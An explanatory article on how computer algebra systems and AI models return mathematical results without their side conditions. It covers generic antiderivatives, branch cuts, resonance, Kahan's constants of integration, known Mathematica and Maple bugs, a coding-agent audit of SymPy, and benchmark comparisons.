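# Dropped assumptions in computer algebra and AI mathematics, and how to detect them

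## What a dropped assumption is

A dropped assumption is a condition that an answer depends on but leaves out. Most mathematical formulas hold only under certain conditions. For example, dividing both sides of an equation by a number requires that the number is not zero, and many rules for logarithms and square roots require positive numbers. Computer algebra systems, which have manipulated formulas by rule since the 1960s, sometimes return a formula without such a condition, and so do AI models that write calculations and proofs as text.

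Mathematica, a widely used computer algebra system, drops an assumption when it simplifies x/x to 1. The simplification holds only if x is not zero, because 0/0 has no value. The result doesn't include this condition, or even x, so a reader who sees only the 1 cannot tell that there was a value to avoid. On a Mathematica mailing list, JH (2010) reported in *Mathematica 6.01 does not know one can not divide by 0??* that the program simplified 3(x − 2)/(x − 2) to 3 even when told in the same command that x equals 2. In *WA says '7x/x = 7' only if x ? 0*, C R reported that Wolfram|Alpha, a question-answering site from the same company, included the condition that x must not be zero when it simplified 7x/x to 7, but not when it simplified ax/x to a.

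Cancelling the x is correct under one of two readings of x/x that Carette and Farmer (2019) separate in *Towards Specifying Symbolic Computation*, so it is not a programming error. If x is only a symbol, added and multiplied by fixed rules and never replaced by a number, then x/x and 1 are the same object and the simplification has no exception. If x/x describes a function, it is undefined at 0, while the constant function 1 is defined there. A user who means to put numbers in has this second reading in mind. The problem is older than computers. Cauchy complained in 1821 that algebraic formulas look universal when most are "valid only under certain conditions", in a passage quoted by Corless (2025) in *Analysis versus Algebra in Symbolic Computation*.

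Simplifying x/x to 1 removes the gap at x = 0. In *Ten commandments for good default expression simplification*, Stoutemyer (2011) counts this as an improvement, because x/x approaches only 1 as x nears 0 and because such gaps are often left over from an earlier step in the calculation. He would still let users ask for the condition x ≠ 0 alongside the result.

A side condition is a requirement on the variables, parameters or objects without which a formula or theorem fails. A parameter is a symbol that stands for a value fixed later, such as a and b in the equation ax + b = 0, where x is the unknown. The usual solution, x = −b/a, is a generic result, meaning a formula that is correct for almost all parameter values but is given without its exceptions. The values at which an answer fails form its exceptional set, here a = 0. A comprehensive result would also cover the special cases: if a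 and b are both zero, every x is a solution, and if only a is zero, there is none. Wolfram's *Manipulating Equations and Inequalities* says that in Mathematica, Solve gives only generic solutions and Reduce keeps all of them. Although the manual documents this, Solve returns x = −b/a without stating that a must be nonzero, so the assumption still counts as dropped.

### Three kinds of software and their guarantees

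A computer algebra system applies rules and algorithms to formulas to factor polynomials, solve equations, differentiate and integrate. Well-known examples are Mathematica, Maple, Maxima, SymPy and FriCAS. Davenport (2012) argues in *Computer Algebra or Computer Mathematics?* that users think these systems do mathematics, when they typically do only algebra. In the 1960s, users were generally experts, and they were responsible for checking that the algebra made sense. Personal computers then brought the same programs to people who did not know they had to check. Some commands are also more reliable than others. In *Reasoning about Coding Theory*, Ballarin and Paulson distinguish algorithms with published correctness proofs, such as those for factoring polynomials, from ad hoc simplification rules. They found that most systems do not clearly separate the two.

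A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says that such models have learned the structure of mathematical language and common patterns of reasoning from billions of lines of code and mathematical text. This lets them produce a great deal of correct mathematics, but no particular answer is guaranteed to be correct, because nothing in the way a model produces text requires a theorem's conditions to hold where the model applies it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes flawed proofs that are "fluently wrong", with the error concentrated in a few unjustified claims on which the rest depends.

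A proof assistant is software that accepts a theorem only when every step of its proof follows from the stated hypotheses. In Lean, a proof assistant that many mathematicians use, a small core program called the kernel only checks finished proofs. The automation that helps people find proofs can contain bugs without letting a false theorem through, because its output must also pass the kernel. In *Certified Computer Algebra on top of an Interactive Theorem Prover*, Kaliszyk and Wiedijk describe a small algebra system they built inside another proof assistant, HOL Light. When a user types x/x, the system returns x times the inverse of x, and for √(x·x) it returns the absolute value of x. If the user first enters the assumption x > 1, the same inputs give 1 and x. The system can also print the theorem behind each answer, with the assumptions that the proof used.

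A proof checker verifies the statement as typed, which may differ from the statement the user meant. Leaving out a hypothesis often makes a formal statement impossible to prove. But Lean gives even 1/0 a value, and conventions like this can make the statement provable with an unintended meaning. Lean's manual recommends further checks when someone may have written a proof to mislead.

### Where an answer can fail

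Some answers fail only at isolated values. The textbook formula for the integral of xⁿ, xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), is right for every n except −1, where the denominator is zero and the integral is ln x. Ballarin and Paulson use this example to show how poorly algebra systems handle side conditions, and remark that the literature hardly ever mentions the problem. A test at a randomly chosen real n will almost never hit −1. Random tests will also almost never hit the exceptional values of integrals with several parameters, which can be much harder to guess.

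Other answers fail on a whole region. The rule √(x²) = x is false for every negative x. For example, at x = −3 the left side is 3. Testing a few random real numbers would very probably expose the mistake. SymPy, an algebra system written in Python, leaves √(x²) alone unless the user declares x positive, as a copy of its guide on DOKK explains. By default, it also doesn't rewrite √(x − 1)·√(x + 1) as √(x² − 1), a less obvious case from Cook (2026), *Simplifying expressions in SymPy*. Among real numbers, that identity fails for every x below −1. At x = −2, for example, the left side is −√3 and the right side is √3.

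The sign flips because of a branch cut. Every nonzero complex number has infinitely many logarithms, which differ by multiples of 2πi, and a program has to pick one. *Logarithm, Exponential, Powers*, a chapter of the DLMF, the online handbook of functions from the US standards institute NIST, sets out the usual convention, which is to take the logarithm whose imaginary part is greater than −π and at most π. Under this convention ln(−1) is πi, while a number just below −1 in the complex plane has a logarithm close to −πi. The logarithm therefore jumps by 2πi across the negative real axis, which is its branch cut. The square root has its cut in the same place. The rule ln a + ln b = ln(ab) holds for positive numbers but fails when a = b = −1, because the left side is 2πi and the right side is ln 1, which is 0.

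According to Davenport, the rule ln a + ln b = ln(ab) requires the imaginary part of ln a + ln b to be greater than −π and at most π. Commands that merge logarithms, such as LOGCONTRACT in Maxima, do not record this condition. Other identities fail only on the branch cut. Stoutemyer's example is 1/√z − √(1/z), which equals 0 off the negative real axis and 2/√z on it. The axis contains infinitely many points, but a random complex number will almost certainly not lie on it.

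When the answer is a theorem, the exception may be an object that does not satisfy one of the theorem's hypotheses. "Every function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a largest value" is true of continuous functions but false in general. The function that equals x below 1 and 0 at x = 1 takes values as close to 1 as one likes but never reaches 1. Language models make this kind of omission when they write formal statements. Experts audited a sample from *MathlibLemma*, a project that generates small lemmas for Lean, and could not prove 31 of the statements. *MathlibLemma* (2026) reports that 25 of these lacked a hypothesis such as continuity, integrability or non-emptiness. The 31 were what remained after the provable statements were removed, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often models omit hypotheses overall.

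Some wrong answers can't be corrected by restoring a condition. In *Good enough algebra = entirely wrong*, the Berkeley computer scientist Richard Fateman gave the example of integrating 1/√(2 − 2cos x) from −π/2 to π/2. Near x = 0 the integrand behaves like 1/|x|, so the area under it is infinite. Maple 7 returned infinity, but Mathematica 4.1 returned an expression equal to about 1.00984, without any warning. The problem has no parameters or free variables, so no added condition could make 1.00984 correct.

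### Incomplete or wrong

Fateman posted that integral to the Maxima mailing list in 2001, during an argument over whether an answer that omits its special cases is wrong. The argument began on 1 October, when Daniel Lemire (2001) reported in *Newbie* that Maxima could not solve e^(ax) = C·e^(bx) for x and only rearranged the equation. A participant in *Expand, factor... as a way to solve, simplify?* tried Mathematica, which gave x = −ln(1/C)/(a − b) and warned that its use of inverse functions may have lost some solutions. He asked whether Maxima could assume that a and b differ. The formula needs that assumption because if a = b, the exponentials cancel, and every x is a solution when C = 1 but none is otherwise. The warning about inverse functions did not address this case. In the same thread, Fateman (2001) pointed out that most systems already make this kind of assumption when solving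 ax + b = 0.

In *Good enough algebra*, Lemire argued that an answer that is "not as complete as possible" is not necessarily wrong. He wrote that Maple makes reasonable assumptions, as every such system does, and that no software works out every case. Maxima also makes such assumptions. It had solved mx + b = y as (y − b)/m without mentioning the case m = 0, and Lemire later showed it answering sin x = b with x = arcsin b, with a notice that some solutions would be lost.

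Fateman replied that the distinction "evaporates" once the next step uses the incomplete result, and that people rely on these programs for calculations too long to check by hand. His evidence was the integral, where he guessed that Mathematica had analysed the integrand's singularities incompletely and that a later step had turned the omission into a false number. Lemire answered that this had no bearing on the exponential equation, where Maple's solution was correct but incomplete. Whether a solution is complete also depends on which numbers one allows. Fateman wrote in *What should "solving" really mean, some literature* that for C = −1 the commercial system Macsyma gives the complex solution iπ/(b − a), whereas Lemire would apparently prefer "no solutions exist".

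A two-step calculation is a fairer test of the two positions. Suppose a machine obeys ax = a², where the operator chooses the setting a to control the quantity x. The first step divides by a to get x = a, which is valid only if a is not zero, but that condition is left unstated. The second step uses x = a to find the setting that holds x at a desired value. For x = 3 it gives a = 3, which is correct, and Lemire's description fits because the formula lacked a special case and no harm followed. For x = 0 it gives a = 0, but the original equation then becomes 0 = 0 and x can be anything. The incomplete result of the first step has therefore led to a false answer in the second, and no division-by-zero error can reveal this because x = a has no denominator.

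So Fateman is right whenever the second step involves a case in the first step's exceptional set, and Lemire is right otherwise. The difficulty for Lemire is that whoever carries out the second step cannot tell which situation they are in without the condition that the first step dropped. The bad case may not stay rare either. Stoutemyer expects that someone will eventually apply any widely used result outside the range where it holds, unless something prevents it.

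Alok Menghrajani had already run into the pattern in *I don't understand in Mathematic* (1998). Mathematica solved x/x + x = 1 and returned x = 0. It had replaced x/x by 1, a step that assumes x is not 0, and then solved 1 + x = 1. Someone replied on the list that this was not a bug, because Mathematica treats variables as "generic" and checking that every cancelled expression is non-zero would make symbolic computation impossibly complex. (Someone who shares Stoutemyer's view of x/x could even accept x = 0 as a solution.) The reply recommended putting the answer back into the original equation, which does expose the 0/0 here. That check would not help the operator of the machine, because a = 0 and x = 0 satisfy ax = a². The false claim in that case is that setting a = 0 holds x at 0.

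## An integral formula that fails at special parameter values

An antiderivative of a function f is any function whose derivative is f, and a computer algebra system looks for one when a user asks for an indefinite integral. The function to integrate, called the integrand, often contains parameters, because nobody wants a table with separate entries for x, x² and x⁴². Corless, Jeffrey and Stoutemyer (2020), in *Integrals of functions containing parameters*, use the word specialization for putting particular values into the finished formula. The specialization problem is their name for what can then go wrong. Sometimes the result is only clumsier than necessary, but their article is about results that are invalid. Its opening example comes from a 1948 Russian collection of integrals:

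∫ (α^(σz) − α^(λz))² dz

Here z is the variable, and α, σ and λ are parameters. According to the article, Maple, Mathematica and MATLAB's symbolic toolbox all returned an expression equivalent to

[ α^(2λz)/λ + α^(2σz)/σ − 4α^((λ+σ)z)/(λ+σ) ] / (2 ln α)

This formula fails at σ = 0, λ = 0 and λ = −σ, because each makes a denominator zero. It also fails at α = 1, where ln α is zero, and at α = 0, where ln α does not exist. Of these values, only α = 0 can cause a problem in the integrand itself.

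Multiplying out the square turns the integrand into α^(2σz) − 2α^((σ+λ)z) + α^(2λz), so every term contains a power of the form α^(cz). The integral of α^(cz) is α^(cz)/(c ln α), provided that neither c nor ln α is zero. If c is zero, the power is just 1 and its integral is z. The generic formula comes from applying the first rule to all three terms without recording its condition.

The special cases follow from the same expansion. If σ = 0, the integrand is 1 − 2α^(λz) + α^(2λz), and its integral is z + α^(λz)(α^(λz) − 4)/(2λ ln α). If λ = −σ, the middle term is the constant −2, and the integral is (α^(2λz) − α^(−2λz))/(2λ ln α) − 2z. Both integrals contain a term proportional to z, which the generic formula doesn't have. If α = 1, the integrand is (1 − 1)² = 0 and the integral is a constant.

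Differentiating the antiderivative, the usual check, doesn't reveal the missing condition σ ≠ 0. Differentiating α^(2σz)/(2σ ln α) produces a factor of 2σ ln α, which the system cancels against the denominator just as it cancels x/x. This returns the original integrand and drops the condition again. Numerical tests at random parameter values would almost certainly miss the problem too.

The formula still fails if the integral is written with two parameters instead of three, as one might expect a competent person to do. Replacing α^(σz) by e^(pz), with p = σ ln α, and α^(λz) by e^(qz), with q = λ ln α, gives a formula that fails at p = 0, q = 0 and p = −q. Corless and colleagues accept that a person can make this substitution, but a system has to take expressions as they arrive, from a user or from another part of the program.

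### Why systems return the generic formula

The generic formula in a comprehensive antiderivative is the one valid under the widest conditions, though Corless and colleagues concede that choosing it may involve personal taste. Printed tables usually list the special cases elsewhere as separate entries. Algebra systems typically return only the generic formula, without its conditions.

According to the article, designers do this because comprehensive answers soon make calculations unmanageable and because many users would regard them as too much information. For example, adding two answers with six cases each can produce up to 36 cases, and the system must then work out which combinations contradict each other.

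Finding the special cases is also hard. Jeffrey, Stoutemyer and Corless (2018), in *What is the integral of x^n?*, an earlier conference abstract, remark that discovering them automatically "is not easy". They present their own list for the opening integral as covering every special case, but it has no entry for α = 1, so that value falls under "otherwise", where the formula divides by ln 1, which is zero. The case where λ and σ are both zero also falls under "otherwise". The 2020 article gives α = 1 its own entry, with the integral 0.

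A user can avoid the problem by choosing the parameter values before integrating. In Maple, substituting n = −1 into xⁿ and then integrating gives ln x, while integrating first and then substituting gives a division-by-zero error. But the value may not be known in advance, for example when it comes out of an intermediate step, and fixing every parameter first gives up the generality that makes algebra useful. Alternatively, the system can stop and prompt the user. SageMath's *Symbolic Integration*, an undated documentation page, shows that system responding to xⁿ with the question "Is n equal to -1?" and waiting for the user to declare an assumption. This suits interactive use better than a long automatic calculation.

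### The forced oscillator

Differential equations show what a lost case can cost. Suppose an object on a frictionless spring is subject to a force that varies as cos ωt. Its position x obeys

x″ + k²x = cos ωt

where x″ is the acceleration, k is the frequency at which the object would swing by itself, and ω is the frequency of the force. Corless and colleagues report that Mathematica and Maple both solved this without any proviso as

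x(t) = C₁ cos kt + C₂ sin kt + cos ωt/(k² − ω²)

The first two terms describe free swinging, and the starting position and velocity determine the constants C₁ and C₂. The last term is the response to the force, and it is undefined when ω = k. In that case, called resonance, a correct response is t·sin(kt)/(2k). Differentiating this twice gives cos kt − (k/2)·t·sin kt, and adding k²x leaves cos kt, as the equation requires.

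When the frequencies differ, the object stays within fixed limits, but at resonance its swings grow in proportion to time. For k = 1, they reach about 5 units at t = 10 and about 50 at t = 100. Engineers often solve the equation to find out whether this can happen. UC Irvine's *Forced Oscillations and Resonance* gives buildings in an earthquake as an example of a system under a periodic force.

The generic formula gives some sign of the special case. The engineering reference site eFunda points out that when ω is close to k, the denominator is near zero and the displacements become very large. An engineer who knows about resonance will recognise this and treat ω = k separately. An MIT OpenCourseWare note on the same equation gives both formulas, each with its condition, whereas the algebra systems left the user to handle the special case.

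Friction in real structures keeps the swings finite, but it introduces another exceptional value. In the undated forum question *Analytical solution of driven damped oscillator with aperiodic conditions using DSolve*, Tschibi described solving the equation for a mass m on a spring of stiffness k with damping d. Mathematica's formula worked for other parameter values but divided by zero when d = 2√(mk). This is critical damping, at which a displaced mass returns to rest as quickly as it can without oscillating, so designers may deliberately aim for it. The generic solution combines two exponentials with the rates (−d ± √(d² − 4mk))/(2m). Matching it to a starting position and velocity requires dividing by the difference between the rates, which is zero at critical damping.

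### Kahan's constants of integration

An antiderivative is still correct after adding a constant. William Kahan, a mathematician and computer scientist, saw that a well-chosen constant can make the special case a limit of the generic formula. Corless and colleagues say that the idea circulated informally, possibly as early as 1959, and that they know of no earlier published discussion.

The integral of xⁿ shows how it works. The constant must not depend on x, but it may depend on n. Writing ε for n + 1, the textbook formula xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) equals e^(ε ln x)/ε, which expands to

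1/ε + ln x + ε(ln x)²/2 + …

As n approaches −1, ε approaches zero and the first term grows without limit. That term contains no x, so one may subtract it. The result is (xⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(n + 1), an equally correct antiderivative whose limit at n = −1 is ln x. For x = 2, where ln x is 0.69315, the two formulas give:

| n | 2ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) | (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 10.71773 | 0.71773 |
| −0.99 | 100.69556 | 0.69556 |
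| −0.999 | 1000.69339 | 0.69339 |

Corless and colleagues give a general method for finding such constants. They integrate from a fixed number A, the anchor point, to z, which gives G(z) − G(A), where G is the generic antiderivative. A breakdown that depends only on the parameters occurs in both terms, so it cancels and leaves an expression with a limit. For xⁿ the anchor point is 1.

For the opening integral the anchor point is 0, and the recipe subtracts (λ − σ)²/(2λσ(λ + σ) ln α) from the generic formula. With α = e, λ = 1, z = 1 and σ = 0.001, the generic formula gives about 499.26. The subtraction reduces this to about 0.757, close to the 0.758 found by setting σ = 0 before integrating from 0 to 1.

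The same choice repairs the oscillator. A standard method builds the response to the force from two integrals, and only one of them needs a new constant. The response becomes

(cos ωt − cos kt)/(k² − ω²)

The added term is a multiple of cos kt, which is a solution of the equation without forcing. As ω approaches k, the numerator and denominator both approach zero, and their ratio approaches t·sin(kt)/(2k).

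### Limits of the remedy

No such constant exists if the integral does not exist at the special value. In the opening integral, for example, setting α = 0 with a negative exponent gives a negative power of zero. The recipe can also fail if the anchor point is infinite. Corless and colleagues credit a referee with the example of integrating sin(pt)/t from −∞ to x. For x = 0 the result is −π/2 for negative p, 0 for p = 0 and π/2 for positive p, so it jumps at p = 0 even though the integrand changes smoothly with p. Starting from 0 instead of −∞ removes the jump.

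Even when a suitable constant exists, the user has to notice that the parameter value is special and take a limit. Substituting n = −1 into (xⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(n + 1) gives 0/0, and an undated page on the FriCAS wiki warns that plugging in the value still causes a division by zero. Numerical calculations near n = −1 also lose accuracy because they subtract two almost equal numbers. With n + 1 = 10⁻¹² and x = 2, ordinary 16-digit arithmetic gives only three or four correct digits.

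Definite integrals with finite limits often don't need Kahan's constants. The integral of xⁿ from a to b is (bⁿ⁺¹ − aⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1), and any constant cancels in the subtraction. For positive a and b, this expression tends to ln b − ln a as n approaches −1. The calculation has to keep the two terms together, because neither has a limit by itself.

In *ParameterizedFunctionIntegrate*, Stoutemyer and Jain present a Mathematica add-on that offers both kinds of answer. In the March 2021 version, the default is a comprehensive antiderivative, and a "Continuous" setting tries to add Kahan's constants. They show that the add-on gives a valid solution for the oscillator at resonance, where the solution from Mathematica's own DSolve fails. The add-on needs extra computing time. By default, it allows four seconds for each internal limit or simplification, and the settings that look for Kahan's constants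 run out of time most often.

Users have also resisted the idea. A co-author of the 2020 article built Kahan's formula for xⁿ into an early algebra program, and the complaints were "immediate, numerous and strong". Even many mathematics teachers called the answer incorrect, although it differed from the familiar one only by a constant. Another co-author taught the idea to beginning calculus students, who hated it.

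### Current versions

Mathematica's documentation still describes generic answers. In a copy from December 2025, Wolfram's *Integrate* says the command looks for indefinite integrals that are "correct for almost all values of parameters". It advises users who want conditions to compute a definite integral with a variable upper limit instead. Wolfram's *DSolveValue*, updated in 2026 for version 15.0, includes a differential equation whose solution is no longer the general one when two parameters are zero. It suggests substituting those values into the equation before solving it.

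The evidence for Maple is weaker. Maplesoft's *Advanced Math Improvements in Maple 2026* lists better reasoning about assumptions and several repairs to the differential equation solver, but no change in how integration handles special parameter values. Maplesoft's *Integral Calculus*, an undated help page, says that the integration command returns no constant of integration. Maple probably still returns the generic formula, but neither document confirms this with an example of an indefinite integral with a parameter.

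MATLAB now does better on the textbook example. MathWorks' R2026b manual page for *int* gives both cases for the integral of xᵗ, ln x when t = −1 and the power formula otherwise. According to the page, the default result covers all values of the parameter t, and a user who wants only the generic formula must set the IgnoreSpecialCases option. But another example on the page integrates e^(at) with respect to t and returns e^(at)/a, with no separate case for a = 0. When a = 0, the integrand is 1 and its integral is t, but the formula divides by zero.

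## What lists of computer algebra bugs contain

Users of computer algebra systems have long kept lists of wrong answers. The lists mix answers that are right under an unstated condition with answers that are wrong under every condition. *Miscellaneous bugs*, a Texas A&M University web page where the mathematician Boas collected faults in Maple, contains both kinds.

Boas asked Maple for the limit of ax + 5 as x goes to infinity. Maple returned signum(a)·∞, where signum(a) is 1 for positive a and −1 for negative a. The answer is correct for every real a except 0, but Maple omitted the condition a ≠ 0. If a = 0, the expression equals 5 for every x, so the limit is 5. The answer is generic in the same way as the antiderivatives in the previous section.

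Boas then declared a = 0 and asked for the limit again. Maple returned 0, probably because signum(0) is 0 and the program simplified 0·∞ to 0. Substituting a = 0 before asking for the limit gives the correct answer, 5. So a user who tells the system about the special case can still get a wrong answer.

Another entry concerns the infinite series whose nth term is 1/k³, where k is √n rounded down. Maple gave 3 for the sum, which is too small because every term is positive and the first four (1, 1, 1 and 1/8) already add up to 3.125. Each value of k occurs 2k + 1 times, so the true total is the sum of (2k + 1)/k³ over all k, or about 4.49. The problem has no parameter, so no added condition could make Maple's answer correct.

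A third entry is harder to classify. Boas declared n and m positive and asked Maple for a formula for a sum of binomial coefficients. At n = m = 2, the formula gives 6, but the terms add up to 5. These values satisfy the declared assumptions, so the formula is wrong under those assumptions, but one failing pair doesn't show whether it holds under some narrower condition. The list also includes a complaint that Maple is inconsistent, because it integrated x² from 1 to x but stopped with an error message when given 1/x with the same limits.

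### Wrong determinants in Mathematica

The determinant of a square matrix, which is a square array of numbers, is a number computed by adding, subtracting and multiplying the entries. If the entries are integers, so is the determinant. The definition involves no division, so no values have to be excluded, and no assumption can make a wrong determinant of an integer matrix correct.

*Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (Durán, Pérez and Varona, 2013) describes how three mathematicians ran into such errors. Karlin and Szegő had proved in 1961 that certain determinants with an even number of rows are always positive, and the three conjectured that this holds more generally. They searched by computer for a counterexample, a negative determinant, using only integers so that rounding could not affect the results.

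One of the three mathematicians, using Mathematica, found what seemed to be counterexamples. Another checked them in Maple and found that they were not. The three went through their algorithms from scratch and concluded that one of the two programs had to be wrong, but they could not tell which from the disagreement alone. They began to suspect Mathematica when it also produced "counterexamples" to the 1961 theorem, which has a proof, and when it gave different outputs for the same input.

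Their research code was too complicated to convince anyone else, so they devised a short recipe. It starts with a 14 × 14 matrix of random integers between −99 and 99. It then multiplies each column by a different power of ten, from 10¹²³ to 10¹⁴¹², and adds a random integer between −999 and 999 to every entry. Mathematica computes the determinant of the result twice. In their printed example the values were:

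| Calculation | Determinant |
|---|---|
| Mathematica, first run | −3.263 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ |
| Mathematica, second run | −8.158 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ |
| Maple and SageMath | 1.951 × 10⁹⁷⁶² |

Both of Mathematica's values have the wrong sign and are more than a million times too large. Durán and colleagues saw the fault in every version from 8 to 9.0.1, on Mac and Windows, but not in versions 6 and 7. They reported it on 7 October 2013, and Wolfram acknowledged "a serious mistake".

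Wolfram needed two attempts to fix the bug, according to a post by its developer Daniel Lichtblau (2014) on the company's user forum. The first example in *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems* exposed a simple typo, which Wolfram corrected in version 10.0.0 in July 2014. The typo had hidden a deeper fault that this example did not trigger. In August the mathematicians sent in matrices that still gave erratic results, and Wolfram corrected the second fault in version 10.0.2, after their article had appeared in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Lichtblau blamed a newer, faster method and wrote that the problem appeared only in version 9, but Durán and colleagues had also found it in version 8.

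Other users tried the recipe. One posted a test that generates a single random matrix and compares two runs on it, ten times over, and reported that version 10.0.1 had solved the problem of differing results. According to Lichtblau, that version still had the deeper fault. The test would also have passed if both runs had returned the same wrong number. Another user, whose copy's exact determinant command gave two different wrong values for a matrix, inverted the matrix, computed the determinant of the inverse and took the reciprocal. This gave the correct value, 2.6727 × 10⁹⁷⁶³, as did an approximate calculation with the entries rounded to ten digits.

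### Checking one system against another

Comparing systems exposed the determinant fault because Maple did not have it. A comparison needs two programs that reach their answers independently and, if they disagree, further evidence to decide between them. Here that evidence was a proved theorem and one program's contradictory answers.

The method is much weaker against dropped assumptions, because systems tend to drop the same ones. Maple and Mathematica both returned the generic formula for the three-parameter integral in the previous section, and both solved the forced oscillator without mentioning resonance. Someone comparing their answers would have seen them agree and become falsely confident. Boas's comparison uses a single system and checks whether substituting the value before the calculation gives the same result as substituting it afterward. This reveals the missing case of ax +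 5 if someone thinks to try a = 0.

A program can also drop a condition partway through a calculation and return an answer that adding a condition can't correct. One of the three faulty integrals in the *Notices* article was the integral of √((2t)² + (4 − 3t²)²) from t = 0 to 2. As Lichtblau explains, Mathematica finds an antiderivative, looks for jumps between the two endpoints, and subtracts the value at 0 from the value at 2. The subtraction is valid only if the antiderivative has no jumps in that interval. This one has a jump somewhere above t = 1, but Mathematica missed it and returned a wrong number. The antiderivative involves elliptic functions with complicated arguments, and Lichtblau calls finding such jumps "borderline hopeless".

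Wolfram's developers changed their working version so that it leaves this integral unevaluated. The change also stops it from evaluating the same integral from 0 to 1, which Mathematica used to get right. In another of the three, the formula was right but the range for its parameter was wrong. The third was the double integral of |e^(2πix) + e^(2πiy)| for x and y between 0 and 1. Mathematica returned 0, although the integrand is positive almost everywhere and the correct value is 4/π.

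Lichtblau considered all three much less urgent than the determinants. He also warned that a finished fix may never reach users, because a change to integration can break other calculations that depend on it. A bug can therefore stay on a list for years after developers have understood it.

### Charlwood's fifty integrals

A fixed set of problems gives a fairer comparison of algebra systems than a collection of complaints. In 2008 Charlwood published fifty integrals. He worked the first ten in detail and chose the other forty to defeat the algebra systems of the time. Maple 11 and the TI-89 calculator each solved four of the first ten, and Mathematica 6 solved seven.

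*Parallel Integration over Simple Radical Extensions in Mixed Towers* (Blake, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of three programs on all fifty integrals: FriCAS 1.3.6, a 2014 build of AXIOM (from which FriCAS descends), and a new integrator built on SymPy. Each program had up to 300 seconds per integral. Blake then differentiated every answer and compared the result with the integrand at three points, using 30-digit arithmetic.

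The new integrator and FriCAS each solved 49 of the 50 integrals correctly. The remaining integral, of arcsin(x√(1 − x²)), has no antiderivative in terms of elementary functions such as roots, logarithms and arctangents, and neither program returned a false one. AXIOM solved 35, stopped with an error on 12 and gave wrong answers for 3.

Two of the wrong answers come from the choice of branch for the arctangent. Like the logarithm, the arctangent has many possible values, and they differ by multiples of π. Rewriting it algebraically can also shift it by a constant such as π/2. The shifted function has the same derivative, so a program that works only with derivatives cannot tell them apart. The shift matters when a non-constant function multiplies the arctangent. Integrating arctan(x + √(1 − x²)) by parts gives a term x·arctan(x + √(1 − x²)), and an error of π/2 in the arctangent makes this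 term wrong by πx/2. The derivative of that error is π/2, the amount by which AXIOM's answer fails Blake's test. In the other integral the multiplier is √(1 − x²), and the same shift accounts for the discrepancy of πx/(2√(1 − x²)) that Blake found.

The third wrong answer is for sec x/√(sec⁴x − 1), and according to Blake no choice of branch repairs it.

Two more of AXIOM's answers, for tan x/√(sec³x + 1) and sin x/√(1 − sin⁶x), are correct only if a square root in the formula has the opposite sign from the usual one. Blake's total of 35 includes them. In pure algebra, √r is a symbol whose square is r, so either sign is allowed, but someone who evaluates the printed formula will take the usual root and get wrong values. No condition on x would help, because the root sign itself needs a different meaning. These two answers, and the two with the shifted arctangent, therefore fall between the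 generic results and the answers that are simply false.

Blake checked all the answers in SymPy instead of checking each one in the system that produced it. For the integral of √(tan²x + 2tan x + 2), FriCAS found a correct antiderivative about three thousand characters long, but its own numerical evaluator gave wrong values for it, so a test inside FriCAS would have rejected the correct answer.

FriCAS and AXIOM share an integrator that Manuel Bronstein wrote in the late 1980s. Waldek Hebisch has since improved the FriCAS version substantially, and Blake treats the gap between the two programs' results as a measure of that work. AXIOM's three wrong answers came from 2014 code and may not reflect later versions. Three in fifty is also not an estimate of how often AXIOM fails on ordinary problems, because Charlwood chose most of the fifty for their difficulty. None of the problems has a parameter,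 so the comparison doesn't measure how often the programs miss a special parameter value.

### An audit of SymPy by a coding agent

Users find bugs only in the calculations they do, whereas a coding agent can read the source code and try out cases. *AI-assisted SymPy audit* (Ryu, 2026), posted to SymPy's mailing list on 30 June 2026, describes an audit of this kind. Ryu, a professor of applied mathematics at UCLA, and a group of students used OpenAI's Codex agent on parts of the SymPy code and were surprised to find "many relatively simple correctness issues". The agent discovered the bugs, and the group verified each one, wrote the report and compared the findings with SymPy's public issue list. Ryu believed that many of the bugs were new.

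Jason Moore, one of the maintainers, answered that SymPy already had 4,690 open issues and that the bugs might be among them. Oscar Benjamin, another maintainer, thought many were probably known and that some would sound simple but be quite difficult to fix. He said fixes could be useful, but SymPy did not have enough reviewers. People were already submitting more AI-written code changes than the reviewers could handle, and most submissions from newcomers got no reply. He was more willing to look at a change if someone else had vouched for it and it was an unambiguously correct fix for something important.

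Moore said that the project accepts bug reports however people find them, but expects a human to do the communicating. The project has reason to insist on verification. In another thread, *Intent and transparency about my research on automated regression testing*, a researcher apologised to the SymPy community for opening issues without strictly checking them first, which had created noise and extra work. Candidate bugs have become easy to find, but a few people still have to spend time confirming and repairing them.

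### Why bug lists give no error rate

A bug list can't give an error rate, because nobody records the correct answers, and a wrong answer gets onto the list only if someone notices and reports it. Durán and colleagues noticed theirs because one of the three happened to use Maple. An audit by a coding agent depends less on luck, but it finds only the errors the agent looks for in the code it examines.

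Counting the entries doesn't give the number of faults either. Several people may report the same fault, as SymPy's maintainers suspected here, and one report can cover two faults, as the one about determinants did. SymPy's 4,690 open issues don't amount to 4,690 wrong answers, because an issue can be a crash, a duplicate or a complaint like Boas's about the limits of integration.

Entries also go out of date. The determinant fault was absent from Mathematica 7, present in version 9 and gone by 10.0.2. Upgrading does not always help, because newer versions can also lose abilities. In 2022 Nasser Abbasi, who runs large public tests of algebra systems, published lists of integrals that each system's 2021 version had solved but its newer version failed. In his announcement, *FYI, CAS independent integration tests, summer 2022 edition completed*, he notes that such a failure may be only a timeout.

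Comparing different systems by their bug lists is also risky. Durán and colleagues complained that publishing known bugs is usual for free software projects but "an anathema" for commercial packages. A long public list may therefore reflect openness more than poor quality.

Dropped assumptions are probably under-represented on all these lists. A generic formula looks right, passes a check by differentiation and works at almost every value, so few users will notice the missing assumption. Those who do may be told that it is not a bug, as one user was after Mathematica gave x = 0 as the solution of x/x + x = 1.

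### What independent test suites measure

Abbasi's tests do have a denominator. He gives the same large collection of problems to several systems and publishes the share that each one solves. *Computer Algebra Independent Differential Equations Tests* (2025) covers Maple, Mathematica and SymPy, with three minutes of processor time per equation. The two most recent full comparisons gave these results:

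| System | April 2025 (19,474 equations) | October 2025 (25,416 equations) |
|---|---|---|
| Maple | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| Mathematica | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| SymPy | 70.5% | 70.6% |

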